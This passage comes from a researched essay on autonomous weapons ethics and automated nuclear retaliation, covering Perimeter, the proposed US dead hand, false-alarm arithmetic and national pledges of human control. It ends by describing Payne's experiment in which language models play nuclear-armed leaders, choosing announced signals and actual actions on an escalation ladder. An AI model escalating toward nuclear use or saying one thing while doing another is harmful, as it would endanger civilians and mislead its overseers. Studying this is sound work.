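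Defenders of the dignity argument could also condemn artillery, but few armies or lawyers would agree. They could instead require an officer to consider each attack rather than each person. Before shelling a position or sending an autonomous weapon to search it for ten minutes, an officer can consider who is probably there and whether the attack is justified. The officer can't do this for a weapon that roams for nine hours, because they don't know where or when it will attack. On this reading, dignity is a reason to limit how far and how long a weapon may search, but not to ban autonomous weapons completely.

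A third option is to distinguish a machine's decision from the absence of any decision. An autonomous weapon sorts people into those to kill and those to spare, while a shell kills whoever is underneath. This sorting is perhaps what troubles people most about such weapons. Yet it is hard to explain why a victim should mind being sorted more than being hit at random, especially if the sorting usually spares civilians.

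Landmines seem to support the dignity argument, since Heyns counts the lack of a human decision about the victim among the reasons for banning them, but they also endanger civilians. A hypothetical mine that reliably recognises soldiers, never harms civilians and switches itself off at the end of the war would separate the two objections. Someone who accepts Asaro's principle must still oppose such a mine, but for many other people, most of the case against mines would probably disappear.

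Simpson and Müller consider a version of the argument that goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that anything we intentionally do to a person should treat him as a subject. They reply that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. A punch in the mouth is an insult as well as an injury because of what it means in our culture. Artillery no longer seems a disrespectful way to kill, and they expect people to get used to robots too, as shoppers got used to self-service tills.

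This is a good reply to the claim that killing by machine sends an insulting message. It doesn't answer Asaro's objection that nobody weighed the victim's life, which could still be wrong even if people got used to it.

The wishes of the people under attack also matter. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that some might prefer a higher risk of dying at human hands, much as some shoppers will pay more to avoid a tax. Others would surely prefer the machine that kills 2. If most civilians in the area preferred the machine, an air force that sent human crews out of respect for civilians' dignity would be exposing those civilians to a danger they did not want. A defender of the dignity argument can answer that people have no right to give up their dignity, but that is hard to tell people trying to survive an air campaign.

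### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser developed a different objection in 2015. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, which rejects the objection, identifies two claims in it: that nobody can turn moral reasoning into a set of rules, and that machines cannot act for the right reasons.

The first claim is a problem for a computer that follows rules written by its programmers, since some case will fall outside any finite list of rules. It is less of a problem for software that learns from examples. Matthias had already noted in 2004 that neural networks can learn distinctions their trainers can't put into rules. How well they learn moral distinctions has to be tested.

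The second claim would hold however well a machine performed. Purves and his colleagues think that an act is morally flawed if the agent does it for the wrong reasons, or for none. A soldier might shoot a gunman because the gunman is about to kill others, and that threat both justifies the shot and motivates it. In their view, a machine that shot the same gunman could not do so for the right reason, because it has no beliefs or attitudes through which the threat could motivate it.

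They support this with the case of a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of a certain ethnic group. He breaks no rules and shoots only lawful targets. Most of us still find something wrong with what he does, even though a decent soldier would have achieved the same results.

A machine feels no hatred, so a closer comparison is an indifferent soldier. He might obey the laws of war only to protect his pension, and spare soldiers who surrender only to avoid a court martial. We might think badly of him, but the fighters he lawfully kills have no extra complaint against him, and no court would convict him for his lack of feeling. This suggests that killing can be permissible even when the killer doesn't act for good reasons, though acting for good reasons is more admirable.

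Purves and his colleagues reply that an army may have to put up with a few indifferent soldiers, but that it would be disturbing to recruit them as a matter of policy. That is true, but the reason may simply be that an indifferent soldier will probably break the rules when nobody is watching. If we suppose that his unit wrongly kills 2 civilians and a conscientious unit wrongly kills 4, it is hard to see what civilians gain from the conscientious unit's better motives.

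One could also reply that what matters is the reasons of the commander who sends the weapon. An artillery shell has no reasons either, and we judge the officer who fires it by hers. Purves and his colleagues would answer that a shell doesn't choose whom to kill. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine that selected its victims would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, although it might be the better weapon overall.

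Unlike Asaro, they allow other considerations to outweigh their objection, so a machine that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers could be the right choice. They do not specify how many fewer, and the answer depends heavily on how bad we think it is to kill without reasons. Suppose this flaw is a fraction *k* as bad as a wrongful death and applies to everyone the machine kills. The machine's total is then equivalent to 2 + 302*k* wrongful deaths, compared with 4 for crews who always act for the right reasons. The machine is better only if *k* is less than about 1/150, so someone who thinks the flaw is even a hundredth as bad as a wrongful death should send the crews.

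That result depends on counting the flaw in every lawful killing. If the flaw counts only when the machine kills a civilian, the total is 2 + 2*k*, and the machine is better for any *k* below 1. We have to decide which count is right before we can use the argument to make a choice.

### Machines without fear, and soldiers out of danger

The best-known case for autonomous weapons comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that soldiers often commit wrongs in war, many of them because of fear, anger and stress, and that machines need not have these weaknesses. If machines can also recognise targets well enough, they could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, though Arkin doesn't expect them to be perfect.

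His evidence for the first two steps includes a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians, which included kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those with low levels. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

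Arkin also gives reasons to expect machines to behave better than soldiers. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching stranger is armed may shoot first to stay alive, but a commander can risk losing a robot, so the robot can wait. The crew of the Vincennes seems to have ignored evidence that contradicted their expectations before they shot down the Iranian airliner, and software need not make that mistake. A robot among human soldiers could record and report their crimes. Heyns wants states to hold back from these weapons, but he accepts that machines would not act out of revenge or panic.

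The survey is good evidence that soldiers have room to improve, but it does not measure how often they wrongly kill people, and it is no evidence that a machine would do better. Fear and anger explain only some wrongful deaths. According to the officials, US forces hit the school in Minab because of an outdated database entry. A machine without emotions would have hit it too. If fear or anger accounts for 1 of the crews' 4 wrongful killings and bad information for the other 3, such a machine would still kill 3. To get down to 2, it would also have to be better at identifying targets, which Arkin listed as an unsolved problem. He wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

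Asaro points out that an armed force can gain much of this benefit without delegating the decision to kill. Remote control takes operators out of danger, which removes some of their fear. But Arkin worries that distance also numbs people to killing.

*Crimes of Dispassion* challenges the idea that a lack of emotion makes killing more humane. It argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets, and erode moral restraint by making killing routine and officially authorised. Arkin's own list of reasons why people kill civilians lends this some support. Besides revenge and recklessness, it includes ethnic cleansing, collective punishment and killing civilians because it is militarily useful, which are often policies that leaders order. Arkin is right that a machine wouldn't think up such a policy, but it might carry one out more reliably than soldiers,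 some of whom would refuse. The "ethical governor" his laboratory proposed to block unlawful attacks would help only if the government giving the orders could not switch it off.

Strawser, one of the philosophers behind the right-reasons objection, also made an important argument for the other side. In a 2010 article about drones, he argued that an order to do something worthwhile should not needlessly risk the life of the person who receives it, violate justice, or make the world worse. If a commander can achieve the same goal without risking a pilot, and nothing else is lost, the commander ought to do so. Strawser and his co-authors find a similar argument for autonomous weapons compelling, even though they see a serious objection to such weapons.

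Suppose the crews lose one airman in every 100 strikes. Using the machine would then save the airman and two civilians. If the machine wrongly killed 5 civilians instead of 2, Strawser's principle would no longer clearly support using it, because saving the airman would mean killing one more civilian than the crews do. Simpson and Müller rule out this trade, and deny that an army may put enemy civilians at greater risk to protect its own soldiers.

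Remote-controlled drones already keep pilots out of danger, so the principle of protecting one's own people is not by itself a reason to let a drone choose its targets. It becomes a reason only when remote control will not work, for example because of jamming, and the alternative is to send people.

### What it would take to show that machines do better

The example assumes that the machine kills 2 civilians per 100 strikes and the crews kill 4, but these rates would be hard to establish in practice. If the machine were no better than the crews and averaged 4 deaths per 100 strikes, it would still kill 2 or fewer civilians in 100 strikes about a quarter of the time by luck. Over 1,000 strikes, the chance that it would kill 20 or fewer, instead of the expected 40, is below one in a thousand. These calculations treat each death as a separate event, but a single bomb can kill a whole family,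 so a real comparison would need more strikes.

The machine and the crews would also need comparable tasks. If commanders assigned the machine to attack isolated radars and sent crews into cities, the machine could have the better record even if it were worse at both tasks. Investigators would have to visit the sites and establish who had died, preferably without knowing whether a machine or a crew had chosen the target. Test ranges could supply some of the data without killing anyone, but the enemy would adapt once the weapon was in use, so the test results might no longer apply.

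The comparison should also include crews who use the same software as an adviser. Arkin needs to show that the machine does better than these crews, or at least that they cannot do the job. Otherwise Asaro's alternative saves at least as many civilians and leaves the decision to a person.

### Fewer deaths in each battle, but more wars

Even if machines were proven to do better than humans in each strike, total deaths might not fall. Heyns argues that people's reluctance to die, lose loved ones or kill restrains governments from going to war. If machines do the fighting, voters may stop paying attention, and governments may use force more readily. He adds that without machines, governments would often send nobody, because the public would not support a ground invasion.

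In the example, the machine can make twice as many strikes as the crews before it wrongly kills as many civilians. If it makes 250 strikes to the crews' 100, it kills 5 civilians, one more than the crews. Counting fighters as well, the crews kill 304 people in 100 strikes and the machine kills 302. One extra strike raises the machine's total to about 305, exceeding the crews' total.

Whether to count fighters' deaths depends partly on whether the war is just. If it is, their deaths may be regrettable but permissible. Some philosophers hold that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have no right to kill their opponents, even if they follow the laws of war. If they are right, and cheap machines lead a government into an unjust war it would otherwise have avoided, all the deaths the government causes are wrongful.

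Critics reply that the same reasoning would condemn any technology that makes war less deadly, including precision bombs. Heyns answers that reducing the risks of war is different from removing them for one side, and he doubts that "war" is still the right word when only one side faces them. But remote-controlled drones already remove these risks for their operators, so much of the worry about easy wars applies to unmanned weapons in general. Delegating the choice of target adds to that worry mainly by letting a few people run many more weapons, or by letting those weapons operate where radio links fail.

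Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and count it among the reasons that meeting their two conditions isn't enough to justify a weapon. They also cite work that argues the other way, on using remote-controlled vehicles in humanitarian interventions. If fear of casualties stops a government from preventing a massacre, making war easier could save lives. Neither they nor Heyns tries to estimate how much more often governments would fight, though that increase could matter more than the difference between 2 and 4.

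### Which objections would survive a perfect machine

Suppose engineers improve the machine until it never wrongly kills a civilian, and suppose its use causes no additional wars. The crews still wrongly kill 4 civilians.

Asaro's objection is as strong as before, because the machine still kills 300 fighters without a human decision about whether to take their lives. His is the only absolute argument of the four. Heyns comes close, but he poses the point as a question for states to answer before they go further, and his report asks them for national moratoria in the meantime. An absolute principle also applies when the stakes are much higher. Someone who holds it must send the crews even if they would kill 400 civilians and the machine would kill none. Anyone who would send the machine in that case gives dignity great but limited weight, and has to decide how much.

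The right-reasons objection also still applies, but the civilian lives saved can outweigh it. The machine now causes no civilian deaths and the crews cause 4, so the machine is the better choice if killing without reasons is less than 1/75 as bad as a wrongful death. Before the improvement, the threshold was about 1/150.

Greater accuracy does not resolve Sparrow's objection, because he wants someone to be responsible for the deaths of enemy fighters too. But his argument applies only to machines that are too complex for their commander to be responsible for what they do, yet not enough like a person to be responsible themselves. If Simpson and Müller are right that whoever deploys a machine is always responsible, the argument doesn't apply to those machines either.

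The arguments of Arkin and of Simpson and Müller depend on evidence that can count for or against machines. If the machine killed 5 civilians, both arguments would favour the crews. Strawser's principle can also count against machines, since it allows a commander to spare soldiers only when the alternative is just and leaves the world no worse.

The absolute argument is against letting machines kill people, so it has little bearing on a ship's gun that automatically shoots down unmanned missiles. Asaro himself treats anti-missile defences as a borderline case that a treaty might exempt. The hard cases are weapons that target people or occupied vehicles.

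## Nuclear launch decisions and automatic retaliation

Nuclear-armed states try to prevent attacks by threatening nuclear retaliation. But once an enemy's missiles have landed, retaliation would save few people at home and kill millions abroad, so a surviving leader might decide against it. An enemy who expects this may not believe the threat. Even if the enemy does believe it, they may try to kill the leader before the leader can order retaliation.

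A machine that retaliates automatically would deal with both problems. Its appeal is that nobody could stop it, whereas armed forces usually delegate a decision because a machine might make it faster or better.

### Threats that nobody can call off

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of this logic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He treated a nuclear crisis as a contest of nerve, like the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. If the other driver sees this, he knows that only he can prevent the crash and will probably swerve, but if both drivers throw out their wheels, both die.

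Schelling also described a milder method, the "threat that leaves something to chance". If two climbers are roped together on a mountain, neither can believably threaten to jump, because both would fall. But one can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to get him to move back.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took automatic retaliation to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, buried deep underground, that could destroy all human life. A computer would connect it to sensors across the United States and set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded in the country. Kahn judged this "doomsday machine" to be frightening, certain to act, persuasive and fairly cheap, all qualities he wanted in a deterrent. But he rejected it because nobody could control it and one failure would kill everyone.

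Deterrence may not need the certain retaliation that Kahn's machine provides. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 from attacking and lose 100 if the other side retaliated. The expected loss exceeds the gain if the chance of retaliation is above 1 per cent. An attacker who sees a 20 per cent chance that a human leader would retaliate therefore already has enough reason not to attack, and a machine would add danger without adding much deterrence. An attacker who is desperate, or who expects a first strike to succeed completely, may not reason this way. Automatic retaliation is most useful when a threat is barely believable because a leader would be so unwilling to carry it out, for instance when a state threatens nuclear war to keep territory it has just seized.

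Besides automating retaliation, states can make nuclear threats more believable by putting forces on high alert, staking a leader's reputation on a public warning, or giving launch authority to junior officers. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, point out that in all of these cases a person must still choose to launch.

### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, that partly automated the decision to retaliate. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, someone first had to activate the system. Sensors then monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If it did not, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official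 in a protected bunker. Special missiles would then transmit launch codes in flight to the remaining nuclear forces.

In this account, the machine determined whether a nuclear attack had taken place and whether anyone was left to give orders, while people decided when to activate it and whether to launch. Other accounts describe a smaller human role. Citing David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin write in *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019) that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. Outsiders can't tell how free the official in the bunker would have been to refuse, or what he would have known beyond what the system showed him.

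Perimeter was also secret, and a machine that the adversary doesn't know about can't make a threat more credible. The title character of Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* raises the same objection when he complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it.

Perimeter could still reassure Soviet leaders. In a follow-up article about five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin suggest that the system gave those leaders a chance to ride out a first strike without losing the ability to retaliate. A leader who receives a doubtful warning has less reason to launch immediately if he believes that his forces will respond even if he dies. Perimeter may therefore have reduced the risk of a launch in response to a false warning.

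Perimeter also created a risk of launching in response to an accident. Safety devices inside a nuclear bomb prevent an explosion when something breaks, but Perimeter treated a broken communications link as a reason to proceed toward launch. A nuclear accident at a Soviet base together with a communications failure might have met both of its conditions. Requiring an actual explosion made such an error much less likely, and the official in the bunker was there to catch it if it happened.

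Russia may still use Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's nuclear missile forces in the 1990s, as saying that the system is functioning and has been improved.

### Authority given to commanders in advance

The United States dealt with the danger of losing its leaders mainly by trusting officers, though the general rule was that only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, traces this rule to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Harry Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his explicit authority. The rule became written policy in 1948.

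Pre-delegation was the exception. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions, since declassified, that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they could not reach the president in time. Presidents up to Ronald Reagan also delegated launch authority in various circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their study.

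Giving commanders the authority to retaliate, like Perimeter, means that an enemy can't prevent retaliation just by killing the leader. The risks are different, because a commander might misread the situation or use the authority without good reason. But a commander who receives an odd report can also telephone a colleague, look for damage or wait ten minutes, even if the instructions don't mention these steps. Britain also relies on people. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

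The United States has also automated the detonation of nuclear weapons, on a much smaller scale. Lowther and McGiffin describe a device on early B-52 bombers that would set off the aircraft's bombs if enemy defences had incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin called for an American automatic retaliation system in 2019 because they thought presidents had less and less time to respond to a nuclear attack. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles reduced that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times as fast as sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. In that time, the president would have to learn of the attack, choose a response and issue the order, possibly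 while moving to a bunker.

They considered four options. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, attack first if intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, or place its own fast missiles near its rivals so that they would agree to arms control. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a fitting response from those the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that AI had failed many times, and wrote that choosing this particular option was not their main concern.

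Under the system described in the follow-up article, the president would meet with advisers soon after an election, go through a range of possible attacks and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of the response chosen for the scenario closest to the actual attack. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons, find the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response itself. A president in a crisis could switch from manual to automatic and tell the enemy, the same tactic as in Schelling's steering wheel example.

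Lowther and McGiffin say that their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide. The president would choose every response, but in automatic mode the software would determine whether an attack was happening and which scenario it resembled. Suppose the president has chosen to answer a strike on missile silos by hitting enemy silos, and a strike on cities by hitting cities. If the enemy then attacks a submarine base on the edge of a large port, the software's choice of the closest scenario could determine whether several million people die.

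The proposal drew much criticism. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) pointed out its "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. Lowther responded two months later in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that he and McGiffin had perhaps been naïve not to expect so much "mostly critical interest", and that they had picked a provocative title to draw readers in. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom the follow-up quotes, wanted a technical debate about the advantages and drawbacks of AI in nuclear command that went beyond "that's crazy".

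Schwartz and Horowitz give several good technical reasons not to automate nuclear launch decisions: warning systems have failed before, nobody has data from a real nuclear war to train software on, machine-learning systems are hard to inspect, and an enemy might hack them. On the last point, an earlier version of their paper cites war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the other side's nuclear command did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Even Cox and Williams, who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces, want a person to make every decision to use nuclear weapons.

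Automatic retaliation is also a poor solution to the short time available for a launch decision. Lowther and McGiffin object to relying on forces that can survive a first strike, partly because it means accepting the deaths of many Americans in that strike. But a faster response would not save most of those people, since retaliatory missiles don't stop the ones already in flight. It could launch American missiles before they are destroyed in their silos, and it might destroy weapons the enemy had held back. If enough submarines and mobile missiles would survive, the president can wait. The remaining danger is that nobody will be alive to give the order, and delegating launch authority to other people in advance would also address that.

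### Whether automated threats work

No state has openly threatened to let a machine launch nuclear weapons in a crisis, so there are no real cases to study. Schwartz and Horowitz instead used surveys in Britain to examine such threats.

In one experiment, participants imagined that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed the order, and in the second, Russia has also switched on the automatic system. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles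 or strike aircraft, and said whether Britain should take part in doing so.

The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 participants. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the human one, and the risk of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of the automated-threat group strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the human-threat group.

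The second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 the researchers surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order. On average, the MPs put the chance of a nuclear attack at 38.5 per cent for the human threat and 39.1 per cent for the automated one. Yet support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated.

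Oddly, the MPs became more cautious without thinking an attack more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, and that nobody can bargain with a computer. MPs may also have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had given in to a machine. These explanations are plausible, but nine points is a net change of only about ten MPs, so another sample could easily show a smaller effect or none.

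The surveys also made the threat easier to believe than it would be in reality, because participants learned as a fact that the automatic system was on. A real government couldn't see whether Putin had given up control and would have to work out whether he was bluffing. He would have strong reason to announce an automatic system and secretly keep control of it.

The wording of a threat may matter more than whether a person or a computer would carry it out. Before reading either version of the nuclear threat, participants read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first survey, 35 per cent thought after this warning that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. That rose to 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. A leader could therefore get much of the effect from an explicit threat without automating the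 launch.

### The alarm of 26 September 1983

The main danger of an automatic system is that it may respond to an attack that isn't happening. The best-known near miss happened on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Its satellites had misidentified sunlight on clouds as the flames of rockets.

Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, suspected a malfunction. In a 2024 article for War on the Rocks, Depp and Scharre give two of his reasons: the number of missiles was suspiciously low, and early-warning radars had not detected them. A country starting a nuclear war would be unlikely to launch only a handful of missiles and leave the rest of the enemy's forces intact. Depp and Scharre write that Petrov reported a malfunction, while Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to pass the warning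 on. In both accounts, he did not tell his superiors that an attack was under way.

Petrov didn't control any missiles, but his report would have shaped the beliefs of the people who had only a few minutes to decide whether to launch. Depp and Scharre use the case to argue that AI often lacks Petrov's grasp of context. That argument is weaker than it was in 2024, since a current AI model could easily identify five missiles as an odd first strike. A harder problem is that even a perfect reading of the sensors doesn't establish how likely an attack was before the alarm.

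### What an alarm means

Suppose an early-warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The probability that an alarm signals a real attack also depends on how likely an attack was that day before the alarm went off.

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was that day before the alarm. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, 100 million days would include about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

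Suppose a crisis has raised the daily odds of an attack to one in a thousand. In 100 million such days, the system would detect 99,000 attacks and give 9,990 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of the alarms would be real.

| Odds of an attack that day | Real alarms in 100 million days | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 990 | about 10,000 | 9% |
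| 1 in 10,000 | 9,900 | about 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,000 | about 10,000 | 91% |

The sensor is equally good in every row, and the alarm is the same. The rows differ in the judgement of how likely the other government was to attack, which is a political judgement about its intentions, its fears and how it understood recent events. Any machine that launches in response to an alarm contains such a judgement, even if nobody wrote it down, because its designers had to decide how much evidence was enough to launch.

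The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike, but its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz write that this bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, in which Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. If Petrov had relied on such a program to estimate the likelihood of an attack, the satellite warning could have looked convincing.

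Petrov's reasoning also fits the calculation. Suppose he thought the odds of an attack were one in a thousand, so that an alarm was 91 per cent likely to be real, and that only one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing a handful of missiles would reduce the chance of a real attack from 91 per cent to about 17. A designer could program a machine to apply this rule, but only by deciding beforehand how an American attack would look, and an enemy who knew the rule could exploit it by starting with a handful of missiles.

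Better sensors would help, but their false alarm rate would have to be extremely low. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real only if false alarms happen once in 100 million days, or about 270,000 years, which is longer than anyone can test a system.

Two independent sensors could in theory reach this standard. The United States already checks warnings from infrared satellites against long-range radar. If each has the error rates above and their errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in 100 million days. But if 1 per cent of the satellites' false alarms coincide with a false alarm from the radar, the chance that a double alarm is real drops from 99 per cent to about 50 per cent.

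As one safeguard, Lowther and McGiffin would require several different algorithms to agree before the system passed an assessment on, and would call in a person if the algorithms disagreed. They compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. The safeguard is weaker when the algorithms read the same infrared image, because a patch of sunlight that looks like a rocket to one could look like a rocket to all of them.

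A state could also limit the danger by using automatic mode rarely. A system that launched at every alarm would have about an 84 per cent chance of launching by mistake if it stayed on for 50 years, but only about a 0.3 per cent chance if it were on for a 30-day crisis. The second figure assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis, but they could be, because forces on both sides would be moving and holding exercises. If false alarms became ten times as common, the 30-day risk would rise to about 3 per cent. If the chance of a real attack on a given day were then one in a thousand, an alarm would be only 50 per cent likely to be real.

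Even 91 per cent may not be enough to act on, because about one launch in eleven would hit a country that had not attacked. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a state would lose by waiting for the first explosion, as Perimeter did despite its faults.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

The Arms Control Association has collected seven national promises of human control, which sound similar but cover different parts of the process. Its list has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

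| State | Main wording | What it covers | What it leaves open about AI in warning and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (May 2026) | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Advice to the president and the carrying out of orders | How much of the warning data and planning a person must check |
| Britain (2022) | "human political control of our nuclear weapons"; also the joint wording with France | Political control, and all critical actions before and after a decision | Which actions are critical |
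| France (2022, cited again in 2026) | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | All critical actions before and after a decision | Which actions are critical |
| Russia (2026) | Human judgement has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | The whole field, in general terms | Which tasks machines may do, as long as people remain decisive |
| China (2024) | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The launch decision | Almost everything that leads up to it |
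| India (February 2026) | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Possibly any decision about the weapons | Whether judging a warning or drafting a plan is a decision |
| Pakistan (in reply to a UN resolution) | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decisions to use the weapons | What makes control meaningful |

China's entry comes from the statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Peru in November 2024. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) called it the first step of its kind between the two countries, and reported that Beijing's own summary of the meeting made the same point. The entry is also the narrowest of the seven, because it covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Software could read the satellite data, report that an attack is 91 per cent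 likely and display three plans for a response. If the president picked one within six minutes, a person would still have controlled the decision.

The American promise of May 2026 goes further because it covers "informing" the president, so a person has to be involved before the software's assessment reaches him. But the wording is looser than in 2022, when the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration added "in all cases" and dropped the phrase about critical actions. The older wording would require a person to take part in each critical step, such as classifying a satellite signal. An official could read the newer wording as requiring only a single officer who forwards the software's assessment. The change may just be editing, since the administration presented the policy as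 a reaffirmation.

Congress has covered less than either administration. Its defence act for 2025 requires "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" but does not cover how the president gets information.

Britain and France signed the broader wording with the United States in 2022. Pakistan endorsed almost the same wording at a summit on military AI in 2024, so its position is broader than its own statement suggests. Britain's separate promise applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which does not rule out such use. China added in a November 2025 white paper that people must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and keep weapons systems under human control. That wording covers more kinds of weapon than the 2024 statement but doesn't mention warning or planning.

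Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow*, a commentary on the national report that Russia submitted in 2026, finds no earlier Russian statement like this promise. The national report also says that the president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is hard to reconcile with Perimeter, which is meant for use when the president may be dead. Moscow could argue that the president makes that decision by activating the system, and that the official in the bunker provides the decisive human judgement.

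In Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, the president would have chosen each response months before the system carried it out, so a government could claim that a human controlled the decision and that the system was consistent with the Biden–Xi statement. The system would be much harder to reconcile with the American promise of 2026, because no person would be in the loop when it carried out the response.

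AI is now used in parts of the process that the narrower promises don't cover. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped to interpret "vast data streams". Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, quotes this statement in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* and warns that algorithms could also draw up a menu of responses for a president with little time to choose. Kimball wants states to keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority and not to use AI to select nuclear targets.

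Governments have done little to turn the promises into rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found it unclear whether the United States and China had taken any steps in line with their 2024 statement. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies ensuring that AI in their command systems would "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Strategic Simplicity reports that all five recognised nuclear powers opposed the resolution, though each has endorsed human control in some form.

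Kimball's separation of warning from launch would prevent a false alarm from starting a war without a human decision, but a president could still trust a false alarm. To prevent that, a state would also have to decide who sets the odds of attack assumed in its warning software and whether the president can see them. None of the seven promises covers either question.

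## How AI models choose in simulated international crises

The nuclear powers' promises of human control still allow AI to advise their leaders. Much of that advice could come from language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions. To see how these models handle strategic decisions, researchers have had them play national leaders in simulated crises.

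### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the best-known experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played out crises between two nuclear-armed states, with a model leading each state. The states were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

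On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (its signal) and chose what it would actually do (its action). Both sides moved at the same time, picking from a ladder of 30 steps adapted from Herman Kahn's work. Eight steps were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was a return to pre-crisis positions. The rest rose through sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats to an all-out nuclear attack. The models read a description of each step but did not see the score Payne gave it. A tactical nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and the all-out attack 1,000.

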